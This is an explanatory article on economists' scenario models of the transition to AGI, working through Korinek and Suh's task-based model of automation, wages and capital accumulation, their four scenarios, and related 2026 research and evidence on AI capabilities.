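# Economists' scenarios for the transition to artificial general intelligence

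## What is an economic scenario set, and what is needed to follow one?

Economists' scenarios for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe possible future economies, which economists calculate with the same kind of model they use to study growth and wages. AGI here means AI that can perform every task humans can, a definition from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). That paper's four scenarios are one of the two best-known sets. The other set, of three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers, so agreement between the two sets is weaker evidence than agreement between independent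 researchers would be.

Much of the public argument about advanced AI relies instead on takeover stories, which are dated narratives in which misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims other than those its developers or owners intend) gains control over humanity. *AI 2027* is a well-known example. Such a story follows one chain of events. For example, a company builds a certain system in a certain month, and a government reacts, which leads to the next event. A reader who doubts one event has reason to doubt everything after it.

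To build a scenario set, economists write down one model of an economy, change a few assumptions in it (such as how much of today's work AI can do or how quickly firms adopt it), and compare the economies that result. The model contains wages, prices, machines and workers. The equations connecting them stay the same in every scenario, so any difference between two scenarios must come from the assumptions the economists changed.

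### Why scenarios and not a forecast

The case for working this way goes back to *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article by Korinek (2023) for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. In May of that year Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had guessed that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years. Other researchers doubted it. Economists could not settle the dispute, which depends partly on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of the work a human brain can do. Korinek proposed planning for several scenarios at once, much as an investor who doesn't know which asset will pay holds several. The article set out three for policymakers and gave each a better than 10 percent chance: business as usual, AGI in twenty years, and AGI in five.

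The scenarios were meant for stress tests. For instance, a finance ministry that raises most of its money from taxes on wages could work out what would happen to its budget in each scenario and fix any problems in advance. Korinek also wanted governments to watch for signs of which scenario was unfolding (AI test scores, investment, adoption by firms, and eventually productivity and employment figures) and to have teams of experts update the probability of each scenario as new data came in.

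Korinek and colleagues wrote in 2026, "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them." They built the set because published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude and rest on different frameworks, so it is hard to tell whether two forecasters disagree about AI or about economics. Running several views of AI through one model separates the two disputes. Each scenario describes how wages and output would change if AI reached a given level of capability and firms used it to a given extent. A critic should specify whether they dispute those assumptions or the economic effects derived from them.

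The drawback is that readers get little help in deciding how seriously to take each future. Economists who reviewed a draft of the 2026 paper disagreed about this, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive guide to the model. Some thought the most extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest one already understated what the data show. Labels can mislead too. Korinek's 2023 article calls the scenario with AGI in twenty years the "baseline", so a hurried reader could easily take it for the expected one.

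### Tasks

The models treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic uses the example of a nurse, who does rounds, draws blood, decides which incoming patients are most urgent, charts vital signs and orders supplies, among other tasks. In this example, the job remains but its tasks change. AI cannot bathe a patient, so the nurse still does that as before. It can help draft discharge instructions, so the nurse does that task faster or better, which economists call augmentation. It may also chart vital signs or order supplies without anyone's help, which is automation. Some tasks are new, such as checking how well an AI system ranks incoming patients.

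The distinction between augmentation and automation matters because it affects who gets paid. When a nurse writes the instructions with AI's help, the hospital still pays the nurse for that work, but when software orders the supplies, the money for that task goes to whoever owns the software and the computers.

Scenarios also distinguish between the work AI can do and the work it actually does. Korinek and colleagues call each performance of a task an instance, so reviewing contracts is a task and one contract review is an instance. Even when AI can review contracts, only some firms will use it to do so. The diffusion share is the fraction of the work AI could do that firms actually do with it. If AI could handle half of all tasks but firms used it for only a fifth of the instances of those tasks, AI would be doing a tenth of the economy's work. In the 2026 model, a scenario consists mostly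 of five quantities followed over time: how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it on them, how much cheaper it makes each instance, how much of that use is automation, and how many new tasks appear for each one automated. Two more assumptions describe how hard it is for workers to change jobs.

### From tasks to a whole economy

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. In a task model, the inputs are the amounts of many tasks, each done by workers or by machines, and the output is national output. The results depend most on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarce ones limit output.

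A toy economy with two tasks shows how strong this is. Its output is 2 / (1/x + 1/z), where x and z are the amounts of the two tasks. This formula has an elasticity of 0.5, the value in the 2026 model. With one unit of each task, output is 1. If machines raise x tenfold, output rises to about 1.8. However much x grows, output never gets past 2, because z has not changed. With an elasticity of 2, the same tenfold rise would take output to about 4.3, and there would be no ceiling. Published estimates of the real elasticity fall on both sides of 1, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge, so the results depend heavily on a number that economists have not settled.

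Capital means machines, buildings, software and computers. It accumulates when people use part of a year's output to add more new capital than wears out. In the 2026 model's economy without AI, the capital stock is worth about three and a half years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, so replacing worn-out capital takes roughly 17 percent of output. Capital accumulation matters for AI because automation that is technically possible has no effect until somebody builds the machines. It also matters for wages, since workers in the tasks still done by people usually produce more when there is more capital around them.

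The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In these models it is about 60 percent in the United States, and the other 40 percent is the capital share. The average wage equals, by definition, output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker doubles while the labour share halves from 60 to 30 percent, the country is twice as rich but the average wage is unchanged. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* therefore leaves open whether wages rise or fall when automation makes output grow explosively and the labour share fall sharply, because the result depends on which changes by the larger factor.

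Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that without AI, US output would grow by 2 percent a year, the labour force by about 0.33 percent and capital by 2 percent. Weighted by their shares of income, 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, the extra inputs account for one percentage point of output growth (0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 2), and TFP growth accounts for the other.

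In this literature, "normal growth" means 2 percent a year, a pace at which an economy doubles in about 35 years. Economists often use this path without AI as the baseline for a scenario's output, so "GDP 5 percent higher in 2030" means 5 percent above the level the economy would have reached without AI, not growth of 5 percent a year.

### Where the models come from

According to Nakamura and Zeira's *Automation and Unemployment* (2018), the first task model was David Champernowne's, in 1961. Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) put the idea into a full model of growth, in which inventions save labour but require more capital, so firms adopt them only where wages are high enough to make the machine worth buying. Nakamura and Zeira later faulted that model because TFP never grows in it and the labour share eventually shrinks to zero, neither of which matches the historical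 record. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offered a repair, in which people keep inventing new tasks for workers while machines take over old ones. In their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), automation displaces labour, new tasks reinstate it, and the labour share can hold steady if the two keep pace. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Aghion, Jones and Jones, keeps the labour share steady without new tasks by making tasks complements. As machines make some goods cheap, spending shifts towards whatever still needs people, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and labour still ends up with around two-thirds of income, although the share of tasks that people do falls towards zero.

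Both repairs fit the twentieth century, so we cannot determine from that century alone which of them kept wages up. The difference matters for AGI because new tasks protect workers only if AI can't do those too, while complementarity helps only as long as some necessary task still needs a person. Models in this family also differ on the elasticity. Aghion and colleagues set it below 1, while Nakamura and Zeira need it above 1 for producers to take up all the new tasks.

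### The field in 2026

For years this literature was small. Its most visible product so far is Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026), *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies dated 4 September 2026 from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of research economists. It follows a 2019 NBER volume on the economics of AI, which included the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones. The new studies come from a conference at Stanford in September 2025. According to the volume's introduction, the organisers asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that AI on the scale of a "country of geniuses in a data center" already exists, meaning millions of systems, each at or above the level of the brightest people in nearly every field of thought and working many times faster. Each contributor then worked out what would follow in one area,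 such as taxes, the organisation of firms, research, labour markets or the risk of human extinction. This is again scenario reasoning, with one assumption fixed for everyone, and the volume is not evidence that the assumption will come true.

Two months before the volume, on 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and to steer AI towards complementing people. The press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at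 the AI evaluation group METR.

The text had close to 2,000 signatures within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which attributed the broad support to the text being short and vague. That seems right, since Acemoglu signed even though his own estimate of AI's effect on output is a little below the mildest scenario of the 2026 set. The signers agree that very large changes are possible and that economics is not ready for them, which is a good reason to write scenarios but doesn't justify preferring any one of them.

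The objections came from opposite directions. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu replied in effect that somebody is already steering AI, since the pursuit of AGI amounts to a programme for displacing people from meaningful work. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed anyway, complained in *AI's economic reckoning* that the text was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow.

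Economists compare roughly three kinds of future. In a wage collapse, machines can do so much that labour is no longer scarce, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. In shared abundance, output grows far faster than normal and workers gain too, through higher wages or institutions that pass on part of the income from capital. In slow adoption, firms take up AI gradually, however capable it is, and growth and wages stay close to their historical paths.

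## How does the Korinek and Suh model link automation to wages?

The idea of a wage collapse comes from Korinek and Suh's 2024 paper, which derives it from a few assumptions. The model economy has one kind of worker, one kind of capital and a fixed list of tasks, and machines can do more of those tasks every year. The wage depends on the share of tasks machines can do and on the amount of capital per worker. The algebra is sound, so anyone who doubts the collapse has to dispute the model's description of work.

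### Small tasks, ranked by difficulty

The model's tasks are much smaller than those in the nurse example. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists teaching economics as a single task. Korinek and Suh break it up into planning the course, recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech, understanding students' questions, grading problem sets and so on. They call these units atomistic tasks and treat them as a fixed set of basic brain functions, each a form of computation.

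Each atomistic task has a complexity, which measures how hard it is to automate. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure complexity by the number of arithmetic operations a machine needs to carry out the task. This often differs from people's sense of what is difficult. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking on two legs over rough ground feels effortless but takes a machine a great deal of computation.

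The automation index, written I, is the highest complexity that machines can handle at a given date. It grows at a constant exponential rate that nobody in the model can change. This growth follows the pattern of Moore's law, under which the performance of the best computer chips doubles about every two years. The computation behind leading AI systems had been growing faster, doubling roughly every six months.

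The distribution function Φ(I) gives the fraction of all tasks with complexity no higher than the index I, which is also the fraction that machines can do. If the same number of tasks lies in every tenfold band of complexity, up to a maximum set by the limits of the human brain, each tenfold rise in the index automates the same number of tasks until none remain. If there is no maximum and tasks become rarer as complexity rises, following a Pareto distribution, each tenfold rise automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so some always remain. Korinek calls the distribution of task complexity the "key differentiator between scenarios" in his summary of the paper in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

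### How the tasks add up to output

The formula for output is

Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the amount of each task of complexity i, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and A is a general level of productivity. Economists call this a CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") aggregate. The formula raises the amount of every task to a power, averages the results over all tasks, undoes the power, and multiplies by A. When σ is 0.5, the power is −1 and the average is a harmonic mean, which depends most on the smallest amounts. The earlier toy economy, 2 / (1/x + 1/z), is this formula with two equally common tasks and A equal to 1.

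For tasks below the automation index, the amount of work done equals the capital plus the labour that firms put in, while for tasks above it only labour counts. One unit of capital therefore does as much as one worker in any task that machines can do. The model assumes that machines go straight from being unable to do a task to matching a worker at it, and that they never get better after that.

Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5 and describe the value as standard. Korinek and colleagues use the same value in 2026 and trace it to an estimate made across three broad groups of occupations. Atomistic tasks, such as decoding a spoken question, are much narrower than these groups, so the elasticity between them could be quite different.

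### When labour stops being scarce

Suppose machines can do a share Φ of tasks and workers do only the rest. Firms spread the capital K evenly over the automated tasks and the labour L evenly over the others, so each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each human task gets L/(1−Φ) units of labour. In the paper's calibration, K is 4.6, L is 1 and Φ starts at 60.8 percent, which gives 7.57 units of capital per automated task and 2.55 units of labour per human task. Because tasks are complements, the smaller amount of labour in each human task limits output. One more worker therefore adds far more output than one more unit of capital, and the wage is about 8.8 times the return on a unit of capital.

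Further automation spreads the same capital over more tasks and crowds the same workers into fewer. The two amounts meet when K/Φ equals L/(1−Φ), which is to say when

Φ = K / (K + L)

With the paper's numbers, once more than 82.1 percent of tasks are automated, keeping every worker in the purely human tasks would give each of those tasks more input than each automated one. Firms therefore move some workers back to tasks that machines can also do. Workers and units of capital are interchangeable in those tasks, so competition gives them the same pay. Every task now receives K + L units of input, where K is capital and L is labor. Output is A(K + L), where A is productivity, so one more unit of either input adds A. The wage and the return on capital therefore both equal A.

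The threshold does not depend on the elasticity. Labour loses its premium once there are more than enough people to do the remaining human tasks, however badly the economy needs those tasks. The threshold also comes before full automation. With capital fixed, going from 82.1 percent automation to 100 percent, when AGI arrives, changes neither output nor the wage, because there are no spare machines to use the new abilities. Everyone still finds work at a wage of A.

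### Why the wage rises before it falls

With an elasticity of 0.5 and one unit of labour, output below the threshold simplifies to

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²)

and the wage, which is the output added by a little more labour, to

w = (Y × (1−Φ))² / A

The table applies these two formulas with A at 0.5 and capital fixed at 4.6.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labour share |
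|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 96% |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 0.06 | 82% |
| 60.8% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 82.1% and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

Two opposing effects produce the hump. Automating a task moves it from scarce labour to plentiful capital, so more of it gets done and output rises. This productivity effect raises wages through a larger Y in the wage formula. Automation also leaves fewer tasks that need a person, so more labour crowds into each one and an extra worker adds less. This displacement effect lowers wages through a smaller 1−Φ.

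As automation rises from 30 to 50 percent, output grows by 67 percent, the set of human tasks shrinks by 29 percent, and the wage rises by 43 percent. From 60.8 to 70 percent, output grows by only 19 percent while the set of human tasks shrinks by 23 percent, and the wage falls by 17 percent. Automating one more task adds less and less to output because capital is spread more thinly, and each further percentage point of automation removes a larger fraction of the remaining human tasks.

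For these parameters, the wage peaks at 1.42, when machines can do 57.7 percent of tasks. The calibrated economy starts slightly past the peak, at 60.8 percent, so any further automation immediately lowers wages unless capital grows. Korinek and Suh chose the 60.8 percent figure, together with the capital stock, so that workers would start with 66 percent of income. They didn't count tasks, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a measurement of the present. It covers everything that capital of any kind already does, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

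After the collapse, the wage is 0.50, the same as in the top row, where machines can do nothing and capital is unused. The collapse would erase a century or two of wage gains from mechanisation, even though the economy produces 5.6 times as much as it did without machines.

Stronger complementarity makes wages rise for longer and then fall more steeply. In another of the paper's examples, capital is ten times as abundant as labour and the elasticity is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent. Because the fall follows a long rise, past wage growth is little help in forecasting whether wages will keep rising.

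These results hold capital fixed, which is the worst case for wages. Korinek and Suh prove that if households save in any sensible way, the wage never falls below the fixed-capital path, because automation raises the return on capital and so encourages investment. At 70 percent automation, doubling the capital stock would raise the wage from 1.17 to 2.19 and the threshold from 82.1 to 90.2 percent. Whether wages fall in practice depends on how fast capital grows relative to automation.

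### Are new jobs made of old tasks?

Korinek and Suh agree with Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks appear when tasks are defined as broadly as those O*NET lists, but deny that any new atomistic tasks appear. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems. The job is new, but it consists of things people did long before chatbots: deciding what output they want, drafting a request, reading and judging the result, and deciding whether to try again.

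If this is right, new jobs don't protect workers after full automation, since a machine that can do every atomistic task can do any combination of them. This part of the argument seems strong and follows almost directly from the definition of AGI.

The argument is weaker for the years before full automation, because the amount of each atomistic task that the economy needs may well change even if the list of tasks never does. If new jobs rely heavily on abilities that machines still lack, the share of work that machines can do would rise more slowly than the automation index suggests, or even fall. The 2024 model rules this out by keeping the distribution of tasks fixed.

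The 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues is more flexible. It lets the number of new human tasks per automated task, which they call the "reinstatement ratio", range from 0 to 1. Using the table above, if machines take over a further 9.2 percent of tasks and no new ones appear, the automated fraction rises from 60.8 to 70 percent and the wage falls to 1.17. If half as many new human tasks appear, the fraction reaches only 65.4 percent and the wage is 1.32. At a ratio of 1, the wage doesn't fall at all. The two papers are compatible, since the 2026 model stops at 2030, well short of full automation, and counts tasks at the scale of reviewing a contract. But a reader who relies only on the 2024 paper will be too pessimistic about the transition.

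Work also may not divide so neatly into atomistic tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), a study of AI agents, follows an older tradition in which a task's complexity depends partly on the number of steps and partly on how much the steps depend on one another. A system could manage every step of a project and still fail at the project. Korinek and Suh could answer that coordination is one more atomistic task, and their breakdown of teaching does mention keeping track of the plan. That answer works, but if whatever machines still can't do counts as another atomistic task, no observation could show that the list of tasks is incomplete.

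Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, sketch an intermediate position. People have the advantage when a task first appears, because they can learn it from a few examples while AI systems need a lot of data. But by doing the task, people produce the data that later lets a machine take over. How long their advantage lasts depends on how fast new tasks appear and how much they resemble old ones. If a new task is very similar to old ones, machines may be competent at it almost immediately. On this account, machines eventually take over each task, but new tasks can support wages for as long as they keep arriving quickly.

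### Is computation a good measure of difficulty?

The paper's case for computation conflates two quantities. It defines complexity by the operations needed to perform a task, but its chart of rapid progress shows the operations used to train AI systems. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, has separate inputs for the two, which together determine which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The distinction matters because a company might train a system able to do a job but lack the computers to run more than a few copies. GATE also makes the growth of computation depend on investment, so a richer economy automates faster, whereas the index in the 2024 model rises at the same rate regardless of investment. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the absence of data as a limitation of GATE.

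The model by Farboodi and colleagues centres on data instead. Each task generates its own data as people or machines perform it, and machines become more productive at the task as that data grows. Firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people. People keep doing some tasks for a very long time even though machines could do them, because the machines remain inefficient at them and computation has better uses.

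Wages also behave differently, rising and then levelling off when capital is fixed and tasks are complementary, without the steep fall in the table. The main reason is that machines keep improving at tasks they already do, which Korinek and Suh rule out. In their formula, doubling every machine's productivity would affect the wage exactly as doubling the capital stock does, so steady improvement would offset some or all of the displacement. The 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues allows machines to improve at newly automated tasks but leaves out improvement in what capital already did before 2024, which they acknowledge could matter for the labour share. Of the simplifications in the 2024 paper, the assumption that machines don't improve is probably the main reason the fixed-capital curve is too pessimistic.

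Task difficulty could also be measured by how hard the work is to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) ranks tasks by how hard it is to carry them out and measure the result, and makes the scale of automation depend on reusable knowledge as well as computation. Wages can then rise where few people can verify what machines produce. Legal briefs are a plausible example. A brief ranks as easy by computation alone, because generating one costs almost nothing, but a competent person may need an hour to find out whether it is correct.

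The sharp frontier in the 2024 model is also a simplification, since it means a machine can either do a task or not. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* treats autonomy as a spectrum and records how often an agent succeeds at each level of complexity, which is closer to what firms face when they decide whether to rely on an agent.

These objections matter less than they might seem to, because the wage formula doesn't include computation. It depends only on the fraction of tasks that machines can do and the amount of capital per worker. Korinek and Suh note that their results hold for other measures of complexity. They could have used computation to derive a timetable, but in the two AGI scenarios they set the maximum complexity at whatever level the index would reach after 5 or 20 years, the ends of Hinton's range, which makes the date of full automation an assumption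 too.

In the March 2024 abstract, the condition for wages to rise forever was that the distribution of tasks has "a sufficiently thick infinite tail", meaning enough very complex work. The later NBER abstract changes this to "If automation proceeds sufficiently slowly", but the rest of the abstract and the economics behind the condition are the same. How quickly tasks thin out at the complex end and how fast the index grows affect long-run wages only through their product, which is the yearly rate at which the remaining human tasks disappear. The new wording refers to that rate directly. It is also easier to check, because economists can try to observe how fast automation proceeds, while the tail consists of tasks that no machine has yet done.

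### One household owns everything

A single representative household supplies all the labour in the model and owns all the capital, so its income equals total output. When automation increases from 60.8 percent to the threshold with capital fixed, the wage falls by 64 percent, but the household's income rises by 31 percent, from 2.14 to 2.80, because its income from capital triples. Korinek and Suh point out that, without market imperfections, their equilibrium is the best outcome the economy can achieve.

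A wage collapse in this model is a fall in what an hour of work earns. The model gives the same wage and total output whether every household holds the average amount of capital or one family holds it all, so finding out who would lose requires dividing the capital among households. At the start, a household with one worker and k units of capital earns 1.40 + 0.16k. After the collapse, it earns 0.50 + 0.50k. The two incomes are equal when k is about 2.65, or 58 percent of the average holding of 4.6. Households with more capital than that gain, while a household with no capital loses 64 percent of its income, the same as the fall in the wage.

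## What happens to output and wages in the four Korinek and Suh scenarios?

Korinek and Suh run four simulations that add dates and investment to the wage curve in the last section, which held capital fixed. A household decides each year how much output to consume and how much to invest in new machines, while automation follows a fixed schedule.

All four simulations start from the same economy, in which machines can do 60.8 percent of tasks. They differ in how fast machines take over the remaining tasks and in whether task complexity has an upper bound. If there is a bound, the human tasks eventually run out; otherwise some always remain, though perhaps very few. Productivity, A, stays at 0.5 throughout (the paper treats automated research separately), so all growth comes from automation and from building the machines to make use of it.

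| Scenario | Upper bound on complexity? | Tasks only people can do | Wages | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No | Shrink by 1% a year | Rise steadily | 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Yes | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | 18% a year |
| AGI in 5 years | Yes | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years | 18% a year |
| Burst of automation | No | Shrink fast, then by 1% a year | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Back towards 2% a year |

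### The four simulations

In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which halves them in 69 years. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, close to the growth rate of advanced countries over the past century, and wages and capital income rise roughly together.

Labour's share of output still falls. The paper's formula puts it at 57 percent in the long run, down from 66 percent at the start, but assumes that households invest 56 percent of output for ever. If they save by the rule used in the simulations, the same parameters give a long-run share of 40 percent, though reaching it takes many decades. Wages grow at 2 percent a year in the long run under either assumption.

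In the 20-year scenario, machines take over the same share of all tasks every year, about 2 percent. Wages rise a little at first, then collapse before full automation, as they do when capital is fixed, and end at the same 0.50. Output growth climbs to 18 percent a year, fast enough to double the economy about every four years.

In the five-year scenario, nearly 8 percent of all tasks are automated each year. Wages collapse after about three years, when machines still can't do roughly 16 percent of tasks. If the capital stock had stayed fixed, wages would have collapsed after 2.7 years, so three years of investment delay the collapse by only a few months. Korinek and Suh prove that once automation is complete, the wage equals A whatever households do, so more saving can't raise it.

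The burst scenario combines the two kinds of task distribution. Machines quickly take over a large block of tasks, for example because AI automates cognitive jobs, but a tail of other tasks remains hard to automate, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year scenario. But investment continues, and around year 9 there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

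The capital needed for that depends on the size of the tail, the share of tasks that stay human. By the threshold formula from the last section, the economy needs 9 units of capital per worker if the tail is 10 percent of tasks and 19 if it is 5 percent, but the economy starts with 4.6. Because the tail shrinks by just 1 percent a year, wage growth eventually returns to 2 percent.

For several years, a temporary collapse in wages would look the same in the data as a permanent one. To tell them apart in year 5, a government would have to find out whether there was still any work that machines could not do.

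### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which makes labour less scarce, and capital accumulation, which makes it scarcer. Their Proposition 7 covers the long run when machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. It applies only if task complexity has no upper bound, because otherwise the tasks run out.

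Let *a* be that yearly fraction (the paper writes it as λg). Let G be the fastest rate at which capital can keep growing in the long run, given how much households are willing to save. With an elasticity of substitution σ, there are three cases:

- If *a* is at most (1−σ)G, wages grow at *a*/(1−σ) a year.
- If *a* is above (1−σ)G but no higher than G, wages grow at (G−*a*)/σ a year.
- If *a* is above G, wages fall to A and stay there.

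In the paper's calibration G is 18 percent and σ is 0.5, so the dividing lines are 9 and 18 percent.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 20% | None (the wage falls to 0.50) | 18% |

The output formula from the last section, Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²), explains the pattern. When capital K is plentiful, the human tasks limit output through the term (1−Φ)². If the share of those tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year, the squared term shrinks by 2 percent and output can grow by 2 percent. Capital can easily grow fast enough to support this. Faster automation is good for workers in this range because it removes bottlenecks faster than it removes their jobs.

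When automation runs faster than 9 percent a year, capital can't keep up. Output grows at 18 percent regardless, so faster automation only crowds workers into fewer tasks. The wage formula, w = (Y(1−Φ))²/A, gives wage growth of twice the gap between 18 percent and the rate of automation, so wages grow 12 percent a year when automation runs at 12 percent. Above 18 percent, the tasks left to humans disappear faster than capital grows, and labour permanently stops being scarce.

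At 12 percent automation, workers get much richer, but their share of income tends to zero because wages grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18 percent. The printed proposition gives a limit of one for the labour share in this middle range, but the paper's own proof gives zero.

The thresholds also help explain the two AGI scenarios, although the proposition doesn't strictly cover them. Both scenarios automate a fixed number of tasks each year, which is a growing fraction of the tasks that remain. In the 20-year scenario, that fraction starts at 5 percent a year, reaches 10 percent in year 10 and passes 18 percent between years 14 and 15. In the five-year scenario, it starts at 20 percent, so automation outpaces capital accumulation from the beginning.

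At 18 percent a year, half of all remaining human work disappears in about four years. Wages can survive automation at close to that rate in this model because capital also doubles every four years, an assumption that deserves close scrutiny. The result also depends on machines being the only input besides labor, since scarce land or minerals would slow the growth of capital.

### Where the 18 percent comes from

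The growth rate after full automation is

G = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

Here A is the amount one unit of capital produces in a year when machines can do everything. Its value is 0.5, so a machine produces output equal to its own cost in two years. Capital wears out at a rate δ of 10 percent a year, and the household discounts the future at a rate ρ of 4 percent a year. The parameter η measures how strongly the household prefers steady consumption to waiting for a richer future. With η at 2, the household invests 56 percent of output in the long run. At the start of the simulations, replacing worn-out capital takes about 22 percent of output.

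The formula calculates a growth rate from four ordinary economic parameters and uses no measurement of AI. It assumes that machines can do every task. If A is 0.25, so that a machine takes four years to produce output worth its own cost, growth is 5.5 percent. If A is 0.14 or less, growth stops. With A back at 0.5 and η at 1, growth is 36 percent.

Korinek and Suh call their value for A standard. In an ordinary growth model, A mostly sets the units in which output is measured, but in their model it determines the long-run growth rate. The starting data don't identify A, because other combinations of A, initial capital and initial automation fit them equally well. For example, with A at 0.25, 43 percent of tasks automated and 1.09 units of capital per worker, their formulas give the same initial labour share and the same 16 percent return on capital. With these values, full automation brings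 growth of 5.5 percent, and the wage falls by about 25 percent instead of 64 percent.

The thresholds in Proposition 7 also move, to 2.75 and 5.5 percent. Automating 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives the fastest possible wage growth when A is 0.5, but a wage collapse when A is 0.25. The direction of the results is therefore much more reliable than the numbers. Full automation makes labour no longer scarce, and it raises growth if machines produce enough to cover their own replacement and compensate savers for waiting.

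Korinek doesn't treat 18 percent as a forecast. In a December 2025 lecture at a workshop on the world after AGI, he said he had "no idea" whether growth would be 20 or 50 percent, and suggested asking how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves. This is close to asking for the value of A, and an engineer could begin to answer it from a robot's cost, its energy use and what it can build in a year.

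Interest rates would offer another check. Korinek's slides for a Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), set the neutral interest rate in an AGI economy at A − δ. With the numbers from the 2024 paper, that is 40 percent a year after inflation, or 15 percent if A is 0.25, and either rate would be easy to notice.

### Does human work have an upper bound?

Whether the distribution is bounded or unbounded separates permanent collapse from the other outcomes, so evidence on this would be useful. In *Transformative Advances in AI and Implications for Economic Policy*, Korinek (2023) asked, "Are the capabilities of human brains infinite or bounded?" A few months later, in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) linked business as usual to infinite capabilities and the two AGI scenarios to bounded ones.

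The argument for a bound starts from biology, since a brain is a finite physical object that can carry out only a limited amount of computation per second over a working life of limited length. Korinek and Suh cite a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy on the computing power needed to match a brain. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* adds the mathematical result that neural networks can approximate any function as closely as one likes, given enough resources and training data. If thinking is computation, machines could in principle do all of it.

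The scenarios depend on where the limit of human abilities lies. The argument that one person's abilities must be finite is plausible, but it shows only that a limit exists. If machines will not reach that limit for a century, the next few decades could look just like business as usual. The approximation theorem also doesn't specify how much data or computing a given task needs. And teams do much of the most complex human work, with combined computation that has a far higher limit than one brain's.

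The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 are evidence about how near the limit is. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The same month, an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about the difficulty of logic problems (Anthropic 2026, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*).

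Research mathematics seemed likely to be among the most difficult tasks in the distribution, the ones that might have kept people employed. Korinek and Suh joked in 2024 that they hoped some of the tasks in writing economics papers were there too. The proofs make it much harder to believe that intellectual difficulty alone will protect a job. They are weaker evidence about work in general, because a computer can check a proof line by line and most work can't be checked that way.

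The model ranks tasks by how hard they are for machines, so success at mathematics is weak evidence of how many tasks remain above the automation frontier. For example, a machine can settle a famous conjecture and still be unable to bathe a patient.

METR has measured progress over a wider range of difficulty. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour. METR also found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

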